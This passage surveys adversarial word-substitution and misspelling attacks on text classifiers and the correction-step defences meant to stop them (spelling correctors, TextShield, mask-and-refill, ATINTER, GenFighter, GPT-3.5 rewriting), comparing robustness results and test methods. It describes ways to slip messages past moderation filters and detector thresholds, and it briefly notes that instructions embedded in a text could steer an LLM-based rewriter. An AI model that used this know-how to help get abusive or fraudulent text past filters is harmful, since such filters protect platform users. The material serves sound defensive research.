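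Greedy search also weakens both attacks, because they never go back if noise leads them to replace the wrong word early on. An attack designed for a random system could retest the leading candidates before choosing one, or keep several altered texts as it searches. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which reports new attacks on a series of published defences, warns that defences with random elements are notoriously hard to evaluate. It also concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to use it.

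### Staying below the detector's threshold

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests a stronger attack on the same system. The system randomises a text only if its detector gives at least a 0.5 probability that the text is an attack. On SST-2, the detector caught about 90% of TextFooler's texts and wrongly flagged about 9% of ordinary reviews.

Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks could produce more natural text by making TextFooler keep the detector's probability below 0.5. This constraint lowered TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 from 60.9% to 35.9% against BERT with no correction step. They took the drop as evidence that classifiers are more robust than earlier work had suggested.

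But any text below the threshold would also pass through the full defence without being reworded. The success rates therefore give a rough idea of what this attack would do to the full system. Multiplying the classifier's ordinary accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives the last column of this table:

| Texts | No defence | Defended, ordinary TextFooler | Defended, five-draw average | Attack below the threshold (estimate) |
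|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 16.9% | 66.2% | 60.1% | 51.9% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 36.2% | 72.3% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 12.4% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 53.7% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 11.3% | 68.1% | 63.4% | 45.9% |

The estimate is lower than the result of the adaptive attack on all four collections, by more than 33 points on IMDB. It is only an estimate because Wang and colleagues had also trained the full system's classifier on reworded texts, which may have made it harder to fool. The attacker would also need to know which texts the detector flags. An attacker who sees scores could probably find out by submitting each text twice, since only flagged texts get different scores the second time.

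The same restriction did not help BERT-Attack. Its success rate on SST-2 fell from 87.3% to 11.7%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 82%. The detector is therefore an obstacle to some attacks, and against those it may contribute more than the random step does.

### What counts as a success

Because the same text can fool a random system on one submission and fail on the next, an experimenter has to decide when to call it a success. Suppose that the system misclassifies an altered review in 30% of random draws. There are at least three reasonable rules:

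| Rule | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| One error in ten submissions is enough | 97% |
| The text must fool the system on one fresh submission | 30% |
| The text must fool a majority vote over hundreds of draws | almost 0% |

The first rule suits a spammer who can post a message repeatedly and needs only one copy to get through. The second suits someone who has only one try, and the third suits a service that classifies many rewordings of each message and takes a vote. Wang and colleagues do not say which rule they used when they re-ran the attacks, though the choice could change the results by more than the 6.5 points that averaging gained on SST-2.

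*Stochastic Security* recommends treating the defence as the average over all its random draws, and judging whether an attack succeeded only after enough draws to estimate that average well. This measure is stable, but it would overstate the protection of a filter that rewords each message only once and lets people try again.

### Random steps in front of image classifiers

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues make the most direct case against random correction steps in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. Other researchers had already used averaging to break five random defences for images, and Gao and colleagues attacked the same defences without it. The attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images when they took suitable steps and ran for long enough. Gao and colleagues explain that such an attack makes many small changes in succession, so the random errors largely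 cancel out.

This explanation does not apply to TextFooler, because its later steps cannot average out a bad early replacement. The attacks on images could also calculate directions from the classifier's parameters, whereas Wang and colleagues used only scores. The image results show that earlier researchers had overestimated the protection randomness gave, but because of these differences they do not show that an ordinary text attack would break a random defence.

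The other argument in the paper applies more directly to text. A random step usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so developers train the classifier on randomised examples until it learns to ignore the changes. If it learns this perfectly, then

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every random version of the step and every input x, including the attacker's. The step might as well not be there. Gao and colleagues prove the trade-off for a simple classifier that separates two bell-shaped groups of numbers, and find the same pattern in experiments. With a defence that combined up to six random image transformations, training raised accuracy on ordinary images above 90%, but the success rate of attacks also rose, to nearly 100%.

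The results of Wang and colleagues fit this argument for one step but not for another. Training BERT on reviews with inserted adverbs raised its accuracy on unattacked reviews from 89.5% to 91.5%, but lowered its accuracy under the re-run TextFooler attack from 71.0% to 52.5% and under BERT-Attack from 61.0% to 38.5%. Training on reviews with synonym substitutions raised accuracy slightly under both attacks. The difference may arise because learning to ignore synonyms helps against an attacker who uses them, while learning to ignore adverbs does not.

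Gao and colleagues accept that random steps make attacks harder for someone who can make few queries and knows little about the defence. Many people who try to get a message past a text filter face these limits, but the protection would end once the limits no longer applied.

### Spelling correction against wider attacks

The spelling corrector of Pruthi and colleagues is deterministic, and they had already tested it by re-running an attack with one or two edits per review. Jones and colleagues then asked what would happen if the attacker could edit every word once, still without changing its first or last letter.

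This change makes the perturbation set much larger. Even the sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 altered versions. An average review in SST-2 has about 5 million versions if the attacker can edit at most two words, and 10⁹⁷ if the attacker can edit every word.

Jones and colleagues could not try so many texts, so they used a beam search. It goes through the words in turn, like a greedy search, but carries forward the five most damaging versions of the text instead of one. To save time, it tried only a handful of edits per word. The tests covered six tasks, including judging the sentiment of reviews, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The averages were as follows:

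| System | No attack | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained further on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| Corrector and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% |

The corrector gave much more protection than further training on typos, but accuracy still fell by more than half under attack. The corrector also lowered accuracy on unattacked text by eight points, with most of the loss on tasks about pairs of sentences. On the smallest of these tasks, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 54.9%, where guessing would be right about half the time.

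Part of the drop under attack comes from the larger perturbation set. On SST-2, the corrector and BERT scored 53.2% in the new test, compared with 68.0% for two edits in the test by Pruthi and colleagues. The new attacker could produce every text the earlier one could, so robust accuracy could only stay the same or fall. The comparison does not show that the beam search was a better attack, or that the original results were wrong under the limits set for that test.

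### Lifting the rules on misspellings

Charmer, a later attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, finds many harmful texts that the beam search missed. It ranks every position in the text by placing a test character there and measuring the effect on the classifier. It then tries every allowed character at the 20 most promising positions, keeps the most damaging change, and repeats the whole process for the next edit, up to ten edits per film review. The attack needs the classifier's scores and many queries, since an average review has more than 200 positions to measure before each edit.

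Abad Rocamora and colleagues first ran Charmer under rules like those of the earlier papers. The attack could use only lowercase English letters, and it could not edit a word twice, change a word's first or last letter, or edit words of fewer than four letters. It still fooled the combined corrector and BERT on 70.3% of the reviews they had classified correctly before the attack, leaving an accuracy of about 26%.

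These results make it possible to compare successive tests of the corrector on film reviews:

| What the attacker could change | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One letter edit | Exhaustive | 75.0% |
| Two letter edits | Most damaging edit, then a second | 68.0% |
| One edit in every word | Beam search | 53.2% |
| Up to ten edits, each in a different word | Charmer | 26% |
| Up to ten edits, with none of the rules | Charmer | 0% |

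The attack in the fourth row could make fewer changes than the one in the third, yet accuracy was half as high. Each group trained its own corrector and classifier, so the comparison is not exact. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the 53.2% was far above the robust accuracy, as Jones and colleagues suspected.

With none of the rules in force, Charmer succeeded every time. It needed an average of 1.28 edits per review, slightly fewer than the 1.47 it needed against BERT without a corrector. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also lifted the rules one at a time, and ran the same test on the robust encodings of Jones and colleagues, which replace each word with a code for a cluster of words. The table gives the attack's success rate:

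| Rule lifted | Corrector | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| No edits to short words | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| No second edit to a word | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| No change to the last letter | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| No change to the first letter | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.2% | 98.1% |

The corrector's design probably explains much of this pattern. It relies on the first and last letters to identify each word, so an attacker who can change those letters corrupts its most reliable evidence. The robust encodings stop nearly every attack that follows all the rules but fail almost completely when a single rule is lifted, which shows the danger of choosing the rules to suit the defence.

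Whether it is fair to lift the rules depends on what readers can still understand. The rules protect the meaning of each word, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that an attacker can damage one word if the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning. This seems right for a spammer, who has no reason to keep to lowercase letters. But changing a first letter can produce a different real word, as when "fine" becomes "line", and a few such changes could alter the sentiment of a short review. On the paper's automatic measure of similarity, the texts that beat the corrector have the same average score, 0.90, as those that beat BERT alone. This suggests that the corrector did not force the attack to change the meaning more, although people might judge the texts differently.

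A real service could place a normaliser before the corrector to remove unusual characters and rejoin split words. That would undo some of the edits the last rule forbids, but it would not restore a changed first letter.

### A corrector trained on disguised Chinese text

The correction step in *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) held up much better against a re-run attack. It protects filters for abusive and pornographic messages in Chinese, where people disguise a character by replacing it with one that looks or sounds similar, writing out its pronunciation in Latin letters, or splitting it into parts. The correction step is a translation network that turns disguised Chinese into ordinary Chinese, trained on 2 million pairs of disguised and original sentences for each type of message.

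TextShield also changes the classifier, so the defence is more than a correction step. The new classifier represents each character by its meaning, shape and pronunciation. If the translator fails to restore a disguised character, the classifier may still recognise it by its shape or sound.

Li and colleagues adapted the TextBugger attack to Chinese and allowed it up to four changes per message. For the fixed-example test, they collected 1,000 texts that had fooled each undefended classifier. For the re-run attack, they started from 2,000 messages that the target classified correctly and let the attack query the whole system. The table gives success rates against one of their classifiers for abusive messages. Pycorrector is a free Chinese spelling corrector, and TextCorrector is a commercial one from Baidu.

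| Defence | Fixed examples | Re-run attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.0% |
| Pycorrector | 74.9% | 83.0% |
| TextCorrector | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Translation network alone | 21.9% | 37.5% |
| Full TextShield | 8.8% | 21.9% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the fixed-example test used only texts that had already fooled the undefended classifier. The attack could produce such a text for about 86% of messages, so a rate of 8.8% in that test corresponds to about 8% of all messages. By this estimate, rerunning the attack against the full system was nearly three times as successful as reusing the fixed examples. Even so, TextShield blocked about three quarters of the attacks that would have worked on the classifier alone, while the ordinary spelling correctors blocked very few.

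Back-translation failed completely when an attack was run again on it. Its reliance on neural networks cannot be the whole reason, because TextShield also uses one. The difference is probably that TextShield's translator learned to reverse particular disguises, most of which have one obvious original. Back-translation has no such original to recover, and the synonyms it receives are already ordinary words.

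The test favours TextShield in one respect, because Li and colleagues generated the training pairs with the same kinds of disguise that the attack used. They also tested it on 2,000 abusive messages that real users had disguised. For messages with one disguised word, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 92.2%, which suggests that the translator learned more than the patterns of one attack program. But those messages were fixed examples, written by people who had never seen TextShield's output.

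Successful attacks on the full system needed about 63 queries, compared with 66 for the undefended classifier, and changed slightly fewer words. These averages leave out all the failed attacks, so they don't show that TextShield was easy to attack. Li and colleagues found that the successful attacks on TextShield tended to be on longer messages, which their classifiers handled less well. When they raised the limit to five changes per message, the success rate stayed below 30%, whereas against undefended classifiers it rose quickly with each extra change.

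TextShield repeated the re-run attack on English film reviews, without the part of the system that represents pronunciation. The success rate fell from 88.0% to 26.5% for one classifier and from 78.2% to 28.5% for another. TextBugger can replace whole words as well as misspell them, but the English results do not separate the two, so they give little idea of how TextShield would fare against an attack that used only synonyms.

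The same paper tested four commercial Chinese moderation services, whose makers had claimed they could handle characters that look or sound alike. In 2020, the attack succeeded on 81% to 94% of messages. The researchers could see only each service's answers, so they were also attacking the whole system, including any correction steps it contained.

### Detectors with several parts

Systems in 2026 can have many more steps between the input and the answer. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) describes detectors of false claims that split a claim into parts, search for evidence, use other tools and combine the results. An attack in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities In Black-box NLP Pipelines* (2026) evaded detectors built on recent language models in about 20% to 40% of cases, using only ten queries and the detector's final decision.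 Attacks that changed individual words succeeded in at most 3.9% of cases, but they could not work with so few queries and no scores, so they were developed on substitute models. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the detectors would withstand a word-substitution attack that could search against them directly.

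## Correction steps aimed at word substitution

A spelling corrector can start with the words missing from its dictionary, but a word-substitution attack replaces words with other real words. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news item in which TextFooler changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", causing BERT to reclassify the item from science and technology to world news. "Hoax" and "battalion" are correctly spelled English words, and only the context shows that they are out of place.

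A correction step for word substitution attacks has to either pick out the words that seem out of place or rewrite every text, suspicious or not. Either way, it may change words that an honest writer intended.

### Finding the words that do not belong

Attacks often replace a common word with a rare one, so a rare word can be a sign of an attack. FGWS (frequency-guided word substitution), a method from 2021, replaces each word whose frequency is below a threshold with its most frequent synonym.

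FGWS can shrink the reachable set. Suppose that five of the eight alternatives for each content word in the example review are rare, and that FGWS turns all five back into the original word. Each position then has four possible outputs instead of nine, and the reachable set falls from 59,049 texts to 4⁵ = 1,024. But FGWS does not affect attacks that use only common substitutes.

Zhu and colleagues tested FGWS as a detector on AG News, a four-class news dataset, with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of unattacked texts. It caught 82.4% of TextFooler's texts but only 65.0% of those from BAE, an attack that takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions. Zhu and colleagues explain that FGWS does worse against attacks that do not depend on rare words.

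DISP, the method proposed in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, uses one network to mark the words that an attacker has probably changed. A second network estimates from the context which word vector belongs in each marked place, and DISP inserts a word with a similar vector. The first network must be trained on attacked texts, and Zhu and colleagues note that detectors trained this way often perform poorly on attacks that were not in their training data.

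RTD-Guard avoids this training by using an existing model, ELECTRA. During ELECTRA's training, one network replaced some of the words in ordinary sentences with plausible alternatives, and a second network learned to spot the replacements. RTD-Guard uses the second network unchanged to pick out the five most suspicious word fragments. It hides these fragments and sends both the original text and the edited version to the classifier. If the probability of the originally predicted class changes by more than 0.3, RTD-Guard reports an attack.

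For the altered news item, BERT gave world news a probability of 0.54. With the suspicious words hidden, it gave science and technology 0.96, which left at most 0.04 for world news. The squared change in the probability of world news is therefore at least 0.25, well over the threshold. RTD-Guard only raises an alarm, but a service could also use BERT's second answer as its classification, which would turn the method into a correction step.

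Zhu and colleagues also explain why a defence should not simply hide the words that matter most to the classifier. In an attacked text, these words are often the substitutes, but in an ordinary review they are words like "beautiful", and hiding several of them removes the evidence for the correct class. The words that ELECTRA rates as least natural in ordinary text are more often names and rare terms.

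With a false alarm rate of 10% on clean texts, RTD-Guard caught 97.5% of TextFooler's texts on AG News and 98.1% of BAE's. That rate is too high for most services, because if one message in 1,000 were an attack, about 99% of the alarms would be false.

All the attacked texts came from searches against BERT alone, so this was a fixed-example test. This kind of test favors RTD-Guard, which relies on attacked texts lying just past the classifier's decision boundary, where hiding a few words restores the correct class. Zhu and colleagues did not rerun the attacks against the combined system, where a search could continue until a text fooled the classifier and also passed the detector.

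### Masking and refilling

Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, hide words at random instead of looking for suspicious ones. They also insert some extra blanks, then have BERT fill in every gap. The system makes ten refilled copies of each text and averages the classifier's probabilities over them.

Refilling rarely removes every word the attacker substituted. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) uses a similar method that hides 30% of the text in each of 11 copies. If the attacker has replaced three words, a given copy has about a 3% chance (0.3³) of losing all three and about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of losing at least one. The method therefore depends on the attack failing when one or two of its substitutes disappear. This is likely for fixed examples from TextFooler, which stops as soon as the label changes. An attack re-run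 against the defense has to find changes that still work in most of the copies.

Li, Song and Qiu did re-run the attacks through the defence, with access to scores. They tested the parts of their system on 100 long film reviews from IMDB, allowing the attacks 12 candidates per word:

| System | No attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 94% | 10% | 5% |
| One refilled copy | 87% | 20% | 13% |
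| Ten refilled copies | 94% | 72% | 60% |
| Ten copies, one model trained to refill and classify | 95% | 76% | 67% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 93% | 86% | 77% |

A single copy gives little protection, probably because each query gets a new random refill and the attack can stop at the first wrong answer. Averaging removes most of this randomness. It also preserves accuracy on ordinary reviews, which a single refill lowered by seven points and ten refills did not lower.

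Using more than ten copies brought no further gain. Li, Song and Qiu suggest that averaging over more copies makes the scores smoother, which lets the attack detect small differences between candidates. If so, part of the protection comes from noise in the scores, as with random synonym substitution.

The last row is the version used for the main results. Its adversarial training exposes the model to small, deliberately harmful changes in its word vectors, and this added ten points under both attacks. The main results therefore do not measure the correction step alone.

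### Hiding the scores behind a vote

MaskPure uses separate models for refilling and classifying, with no adversarial training. One of its experiments changes only how the system combines the classifier's outputs for the 11 copies. In a smaller example from the paper, five copies of a text receive probabilities of 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.16 for the first of two classes. The system can report the average, 0.726, or the share of copies that favor the first class, 0.8. It can also report 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other, which reveals only the label.

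Gietz and Kalita re-ran TextFooler against each version on 1,000 items from AG News:

| What the system reports | 12 candidates per word | 50 candidates per word |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone, probabilities | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| MaskPure, average probability | 63.9% | 53.5% |
| MaskPure, share of votes | 76.3% | 69.3% |
| MaskPure, winning class only | 85.8% | 84.0% |

The last two versions always choose the same class from the same 11 copies, so they have the same robust accuracy. Apart from chance, the gap between their measured figures, almost 15 points with 50 candidates, can only come from the search. The lower figure is the better estimate for both. When TextFooler receives only the winning class, it cannot identify which substitutions bring it closer to success, so it gains almost nothing from a longer list of candidates.

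Hiding the scores may also explain why MaskPure seems to improve on the earlier method. On IMDB reviews with 12 candidates, MaskPure scored 82% when it reported only the winning class and 73% when it reported the average. The 73% is close to the 72% that Li, Song and Qiu measured for ten refilled copies without their extra training.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) had already reported this effect in a comparison of defences. SAFER, which classifies many randomly reworded copies of a text, scored 31.8% under TextFooler on AG News when it averaged its outputs and 78.6% when it took a vote. They explain that an attack like TextFooler leaves a word unchanged if no substitute lowers the score, which happens often when nearly all the copies vote the same way. They recommend averaging in research because the field lacked effective attacks on voting systems. A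 service that already hides its scores can still use a vote, but it should test the system with label-only attacks.

### Rewriting the whole text

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a language model to undo attacks. Their system, ATINTER, is based on T5, a model that turns one text into another. They ran TextFooler on a classifier's training texts and kept every intermediate version, x′₁, x′₂, …, x′ₖ, as well as the final one. They then trained the rewriter t so that

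t(x′ᵢ) = x for every i, and t(x) = x.

The first rule trains the model to restore the original text from any stage of an attack, and the second trains it to leave ordinary text unchanged. Unlike a random step, the model can repair a few texts without damaging every text. Accuracy without an attack fell by at most half a point on each of the four collections tested.

Gupta and colleagues re-ran five attacks with access to scores and no limit on queries. The table gives the share of attacks that failed on SST-2, the collection of short film reviews, and on AG News:

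| Attack | SST-2, BERT alone | SST-2, with ATINTER | AG News, BERT alone | AG News, with ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% | 73.0% |
| PWWS (another synonym attack) | 13.4% | 22.9% | 43.2% | 63.9% |
| TextBugger | 31.3% | 40.5% | 47.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepWordBug | 18.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% | 49.7% |
| BAE | 33.9% | 34.2% | 84.8% | 87.3% |

The rewriter helped most against the attack it was trained on. It also helped against misspellings, which were not in its training data, but hardly helped against BAE. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because BAE chooses substitutes with a language model. Such words fit their context, so the rewriter may be less likely to change them.

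Larger rewriters stopped more attacks. On SST-2, the average failure rate of the five attacks rose only from 20.4% without a rewriter to 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter T5. With a 3-billion-parameter T5 it rose to 45.9%, so more than half of the attempts still succeeded. That T5 takes far more compute to run than the classifier it protects, which has only about 110 million parameters.

*GenFighter*, by Islam, Serra and Jajodia (2024), uses a general paraphraser and looks for paraphrases that resemble the classifier's training texts. Islam and colleagues assume that attacked texts produce unusual internal representations in the classifier. They first train the classifier on original texts and paraphrases, then fit a statistical model to its internal representations of these texts. The model gives every text a normality score, which is higher for texts that resemble the training data.

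The system paraphrases each new text several times, scores the original and the paraphrases for how normal they are, and keeps the most normal ones. If these still score below a threshold, it paraphrases them again, for a limited number of rounds. Finally, it classifies the texts it has kept and averages the results, giving more weight to the more normal texts.

Paraphrasing accounted for only part of the improvement. When the classifier was RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, its accuracy on AG News under a re-run TextFooler attack was 49.6% with no defence, 59.7% with training on paraphrases and 79.7% with the full system.

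*Adversarial Text Purification* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) used a general language model, GPT-3.5, to repair attacked texts. It reports 81.3% accuracy for a BERT classifier on AG News, but the prompt behind that figure included the correct class and requested a sentence that the classifier would put in it. In practice, a defender would not know the correct class, which is what the classifier is used to predict.

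A shorter prompt, which didn't tell the model to steer the text towards its correct class, scored 78%. Moraffah and colleagues take this as evidence that the method also works when the correct class is unknown. A plain request for a paraphrase scored 52.7%. This is the most realistic of the three figures, since the prompt gave the model only the altered text to work from. But the test used fixed examples, so no attacker searched for changes that would survive the rewriting.

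GPT-3.5 did not always restore the original words. It turned one altered version of the police item into a fluent sentence about an e-mail scam aimed at a "deception battalion massa", which the classifier put in the correct class with a probability of 0.994. In another item, prices fell because a sharp rise in energy costs had reversed, but in the repaired version they fell because energy costs had risen. The classifier still chose the correct class, but the factual error would matter if a service used the rewritten text for anything besides classification.

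### Why the figures are hard to compare

The table compares the tests, all of which use AG News, with BERT as the classifier. Results before each arrow are for BERT alone, and those after it are for the combined system.

| Correction step | Test | Access | Query limit | No attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-and-refill, 12 candidates | Re-run | Scores | None stated | 92.0% → 90.6% | 32.8% → 61.5% |
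| Mask-and-refill, 50 candidates | Re-run | Scores | None stated | 92.0% → 90.6% | 19.4% → 34.9% |
| MaskPure, average, 50 candidates | Re-run | Scores | None stated | 95.9% → 95.6% | 16.5% → 53.5% |
| MaskPure, winning class, 50 candidates | Re-run | Label only | None stated | 95.9% → 95.6% | 16.5% → 84.0% |
| ATINTER | Re-run | Scores | Unlimited | 94.9% → 94.7% | 18.2% → 73.0% |
| GenFighter | Re-run | Scores | None stated | 94.6% → 94.4% | 46.7% → 77.5% |
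| GPT-3.5, plain paraphrase, 50 candidates | Fixed examples | None | – | Not measured | 19.4% → 52.7% |
| FGWS as a detector | Fixed examples | None | – | 10% flagged | 82.4% flagged |
| RTD-Guard | Fixed examples | None | – | 10% flagged | 97.5% flagged |

Accuracy under attack varies between papers almost as much without a defence as with one. TextFooler left undefended BERT with an accuracy of 16.5% in one paper and 46.7% in another. Islam and colleagues used a different software library from the others, and its version of TextFooler seems to be weaker. ATINTER's figures are shares of attacks that failed. If the attack skipped texts that the system already misclassified, as is usual, these figures leave those texts out, and its 73.0% would correspond to an accuracy of about 69%.

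Results for the same defence can also vary widely. Bao and colleagues reported that their detector and random synonym substitution kept accuracy on SST-2 at 75.6% under a re-run TextFooler attack. When Gupta and colleagues tested the same defence against the same attack on SST-2, 19.5% of the attacks failed. Their undefended BERT also did much worse than Bao and colleagues' (4.8% compared with 39.8%), so they probably let the attack make more changes.

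None of these re-run attacks had a strict query limit, so they tested the defences harder than attacks on a service with a limit would. The defences also increased the number of queries the attacks used. ATINTER raised TextFooler's average from 334 queries to 520 on AG News. GenFighter raised it from 604 to 1,000 on IMDB, but only from 168 to 194 on AG News. That 15% increase on AG News would stop very few attackers, although Islam and colleagues argue that the extra queries make attacks infeasible in practice.

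### The attacker's word list

The results of mask-and-refill depend heavily on how many candidates the attack may consider for each word. The table gives the main results of Li, Song and Qiu with BERT (the longer list for BERT-Attack had 48 candidates):

| Texts and attack | BERT alone, 12 | BERT alone, 48 or 50 | Mask-and-refill, 12 | Mask-and-refill, 48 or 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 20.4% | 2.8% | 81.5% | 51.0% |
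| IMDB, BERT-Attack | 18.5% | 3.2% | 76.7% | 44.5% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 32.8% | 19.4% | 61.5% | 34.9% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 34.3% | 14.1% | 49.7% | 22.5% |

With the short list, mask-and-refill on IMDB seems to come within about 12 points of the accuracy BERT has when it isn't attacked. With the long list, the defended system misclassifies about half of the reviews. On AG News, the defended system with the long list is only slightly more accurate than BERT alone with the short one.

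A longer candidate list enlarges the perturbation set quickly. For a text with five content words, 12 candidates per word give 13⁵ = 371,293 versions, and 50 candidates per word give 51⁵, or about 345 million. TextFooler's longer list includes every candidate in the shorter one, so switching to it cannot raise robust accuracy.

Li, Xu and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 10 to 70 in attacks on undefended BERT. Accuracy fell steadily at first but hardly changed beyond 50, so they chose 50 as the standard for their comparison. With 50 candidates the attack is about as strong as it can be, but a word's fiftieth neighbour may not be a synonym. They warn that longer lists produce worse texts.

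Three of the defences that Li, Xu and colleagues compared use a list of synonyms when training or running the classifier. Giving these defences the attacker's list instead of a different one raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News by 11 to 16 points. They advise researchers to assume that the defender does not know the attacker's list, since a real service cannot choose which words an attacker uses. Mask-and-refill needs no such list, so its results are more realistic in this respect.

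### Can the attacker steer the rewriter?

A rewriter is usually another neural network, so the attacker's wording may influence what it writes. Gupta and colleagues accept that somebody could attack ATINTER itself, but argue that this would be difficult because the attacker never sees the rewriter's scores, and because small changes to such a model's input rarely produce small, controlled changes in its output. They did not test either claim and advise users to check for themselves.

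The first reason is weak, because the final answer already reflects whatever the rewriter did. TextFooler still succeeded three times out of four in their own tests on SST-2. The second reason is more plausible, since an unpredictable rewriter makes a greedy search less efficient. But an attacker does not need fine control if one of several hundred attempts happens to produce a harmful text.

The best evidence comes from GenFighter, because Islam and colleagues ran both kinds of test. The table gives accuracy with RoBERTa as the classifier:

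| Texts and attack | No defence | Fixed examples | Re-run attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 49.6% | 87.4% | 79.7% |
| AG News, PWWS | 54.9% | 84.2% | 78.3% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 58.3% | 75.9% | 65.8% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 33.6% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 35.2% | 56.3% | 51.2% |
| SST-2, BERT-Attack | 25.9% | 50.4% | 27.6% |

On short reviews, GenFighter seems to double the classifier's accuracy against BERT-Attack when the attack texts were generated against the classifier alone. Almost all of that gain disappears when BERT-Attack searches against the classifier and GenFighter together. TextFooler gains nothing from doing the same on these reviews. The difference probably arises because BERT-Attack substitutes words that fit the sentence, which a paraphraser is unlikely to replace and which do not make the text look unusual. BAE, which ATINTER failed to stop,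 chooses words in a similar way.

An attack designed for GenFighter could probably succeed more often. The attacker's text stays among the candidates, and if it has the highest normality score, it gets the largest weight in the final average. An attack that looked for substitutions with high normality scores would exploit the defence's selection rule. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that attacks closer to the training data may exist and call for research on them.

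Correcting text with a general language model adds another risk. Moraffah and colleagues place the suspect text inside a prompt to GPT-3.5, so the sender could include instructions to the model. They tested only TextFooler's word substitutions, which contain no instructions, so their results don't show how GPT-3.5 would respond to such instructions.

White-box tests of these defences are also lacking. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, survey defences that add noise to an input and then remove it. For text classifiers they list mask-and-refill, MaskPure and DiffuseDef. DiffuseDef works inside the classifier, where it adds random noise to the numbers that represent the text, removes the noise in several steps with a trained network, and averages the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that nobody had tested any of the three with an attack that calculates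 its changes through the noise-removing step. When researchers attacked similar image defences this way in 2024, robust accuracy fell by about 20 points on one dataset and 10 on another. Text changes in whole words, so the same calculation would be harder to use, and the loss could be smaller.

### A search that found nothing to change

In one recent experiment, a classifier seemed to resist word substitution without any correction step. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) attacked a RoBERTa classifier that decides whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Their greedy search took candidates from BERT and kept the substitution that most lowered the machine score. In 49 of 50 texts, the search found no substitution worth making. They conclude that the classifier's evidence is probably spread over the whole text rather than concentrated in a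 few words.

But the classifier was also strongly biased towards the label "machine". It gave machine-written texts an average score of 0.999, where anything above 0.5 counts as machine-written, and it wrongly flagged 76.3% of human-written formal texts. A classifier that gave every text the same label would resist every attack but be useless. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false alarms, but the classifier then detected only 1.2% of machine-written texts.

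Scores so close to 1 may also have hidden the effect of each substitution, much as voting does in MaskPure, and a greedy search can miss changes that work only in combination. Replacing a fifth of the letters with look-alikes from other alphabets got 41% of texts past the same classifier. Creanga and Dinu reduced this to 2% by adding a table that mapped the letters back.

### Do the substitutions keep their meaning?

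All the figures for accuracy under attack count an attack as successful if it changes the label and the altered text passes the attack's automatic filters. Many such texts would not pass a human reader. Zhu and colleagues show an Olympic report in which a gold medal became a "gold decorating" and an individual time trial became "capita time experiments". In another item, the name of a Russian orphan, Victoria, was replaced with "Clockwork". Some substitutes, such as "leiter", are not English.

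The filters explain part of this. Li, Xu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.84 between the original and the altered text, and let the attack replace no more than 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in an IMDB review. They note that some attacks change every word when there is no limit on replacements. Li, Song and Qiu set the similarity threshold at 0.7 for IMDB and 0.5 for AG News. These looser settings allow stronger attacks but let through more texts that few people would accept as paraphrases. Li, Song and Qiu suspect that this is why their defence does so much worse with 50 candidates, and urge researchers to design attacks with tighter constraints.

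Whether a garbled text should count as a successful attack depends on what the test is for. The Olympic report is still clearly about sport despite its odd wording, so a classifier that calls it science has made a mistake. A film review is different because a substitution can change the opinion it expresses, as probably happened in many of the short reviews that Guo and colleagues altered. An attacker with a message to deliver must also keep the text understandable, since a fraudulent e-mail that nobody can understand will not deceive anyone.

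Excluding adversarial texts that lost their original meaning could change the results considerably. With 50 candidates, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of mask-and-refill on IMDB from 93% to 51%. If half of the successful texts had lost their meaning, excluding them would raise accuracy under attack to 72%. This would still be an upper limit on robust accuracy for changes that keep the meaning, because an attack restricted to such changes from the start might still succeed on some of those reviews.

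Tighter constraints can also help the attacker. Zhu and colleagues tested their detectors on a version of TextFooler with stricter rules for grammar and fluency. On AG News, FGWS caught 64.1% of its texts, down from 82.4% with the original version. A simpler detector, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, caught 31.4%, down from 69.5%. RTD-Guard caught all of the stricter version's texts, so the more natural substitutions were still detectable, at least when the attacker was not trying to evade ELECTRA.

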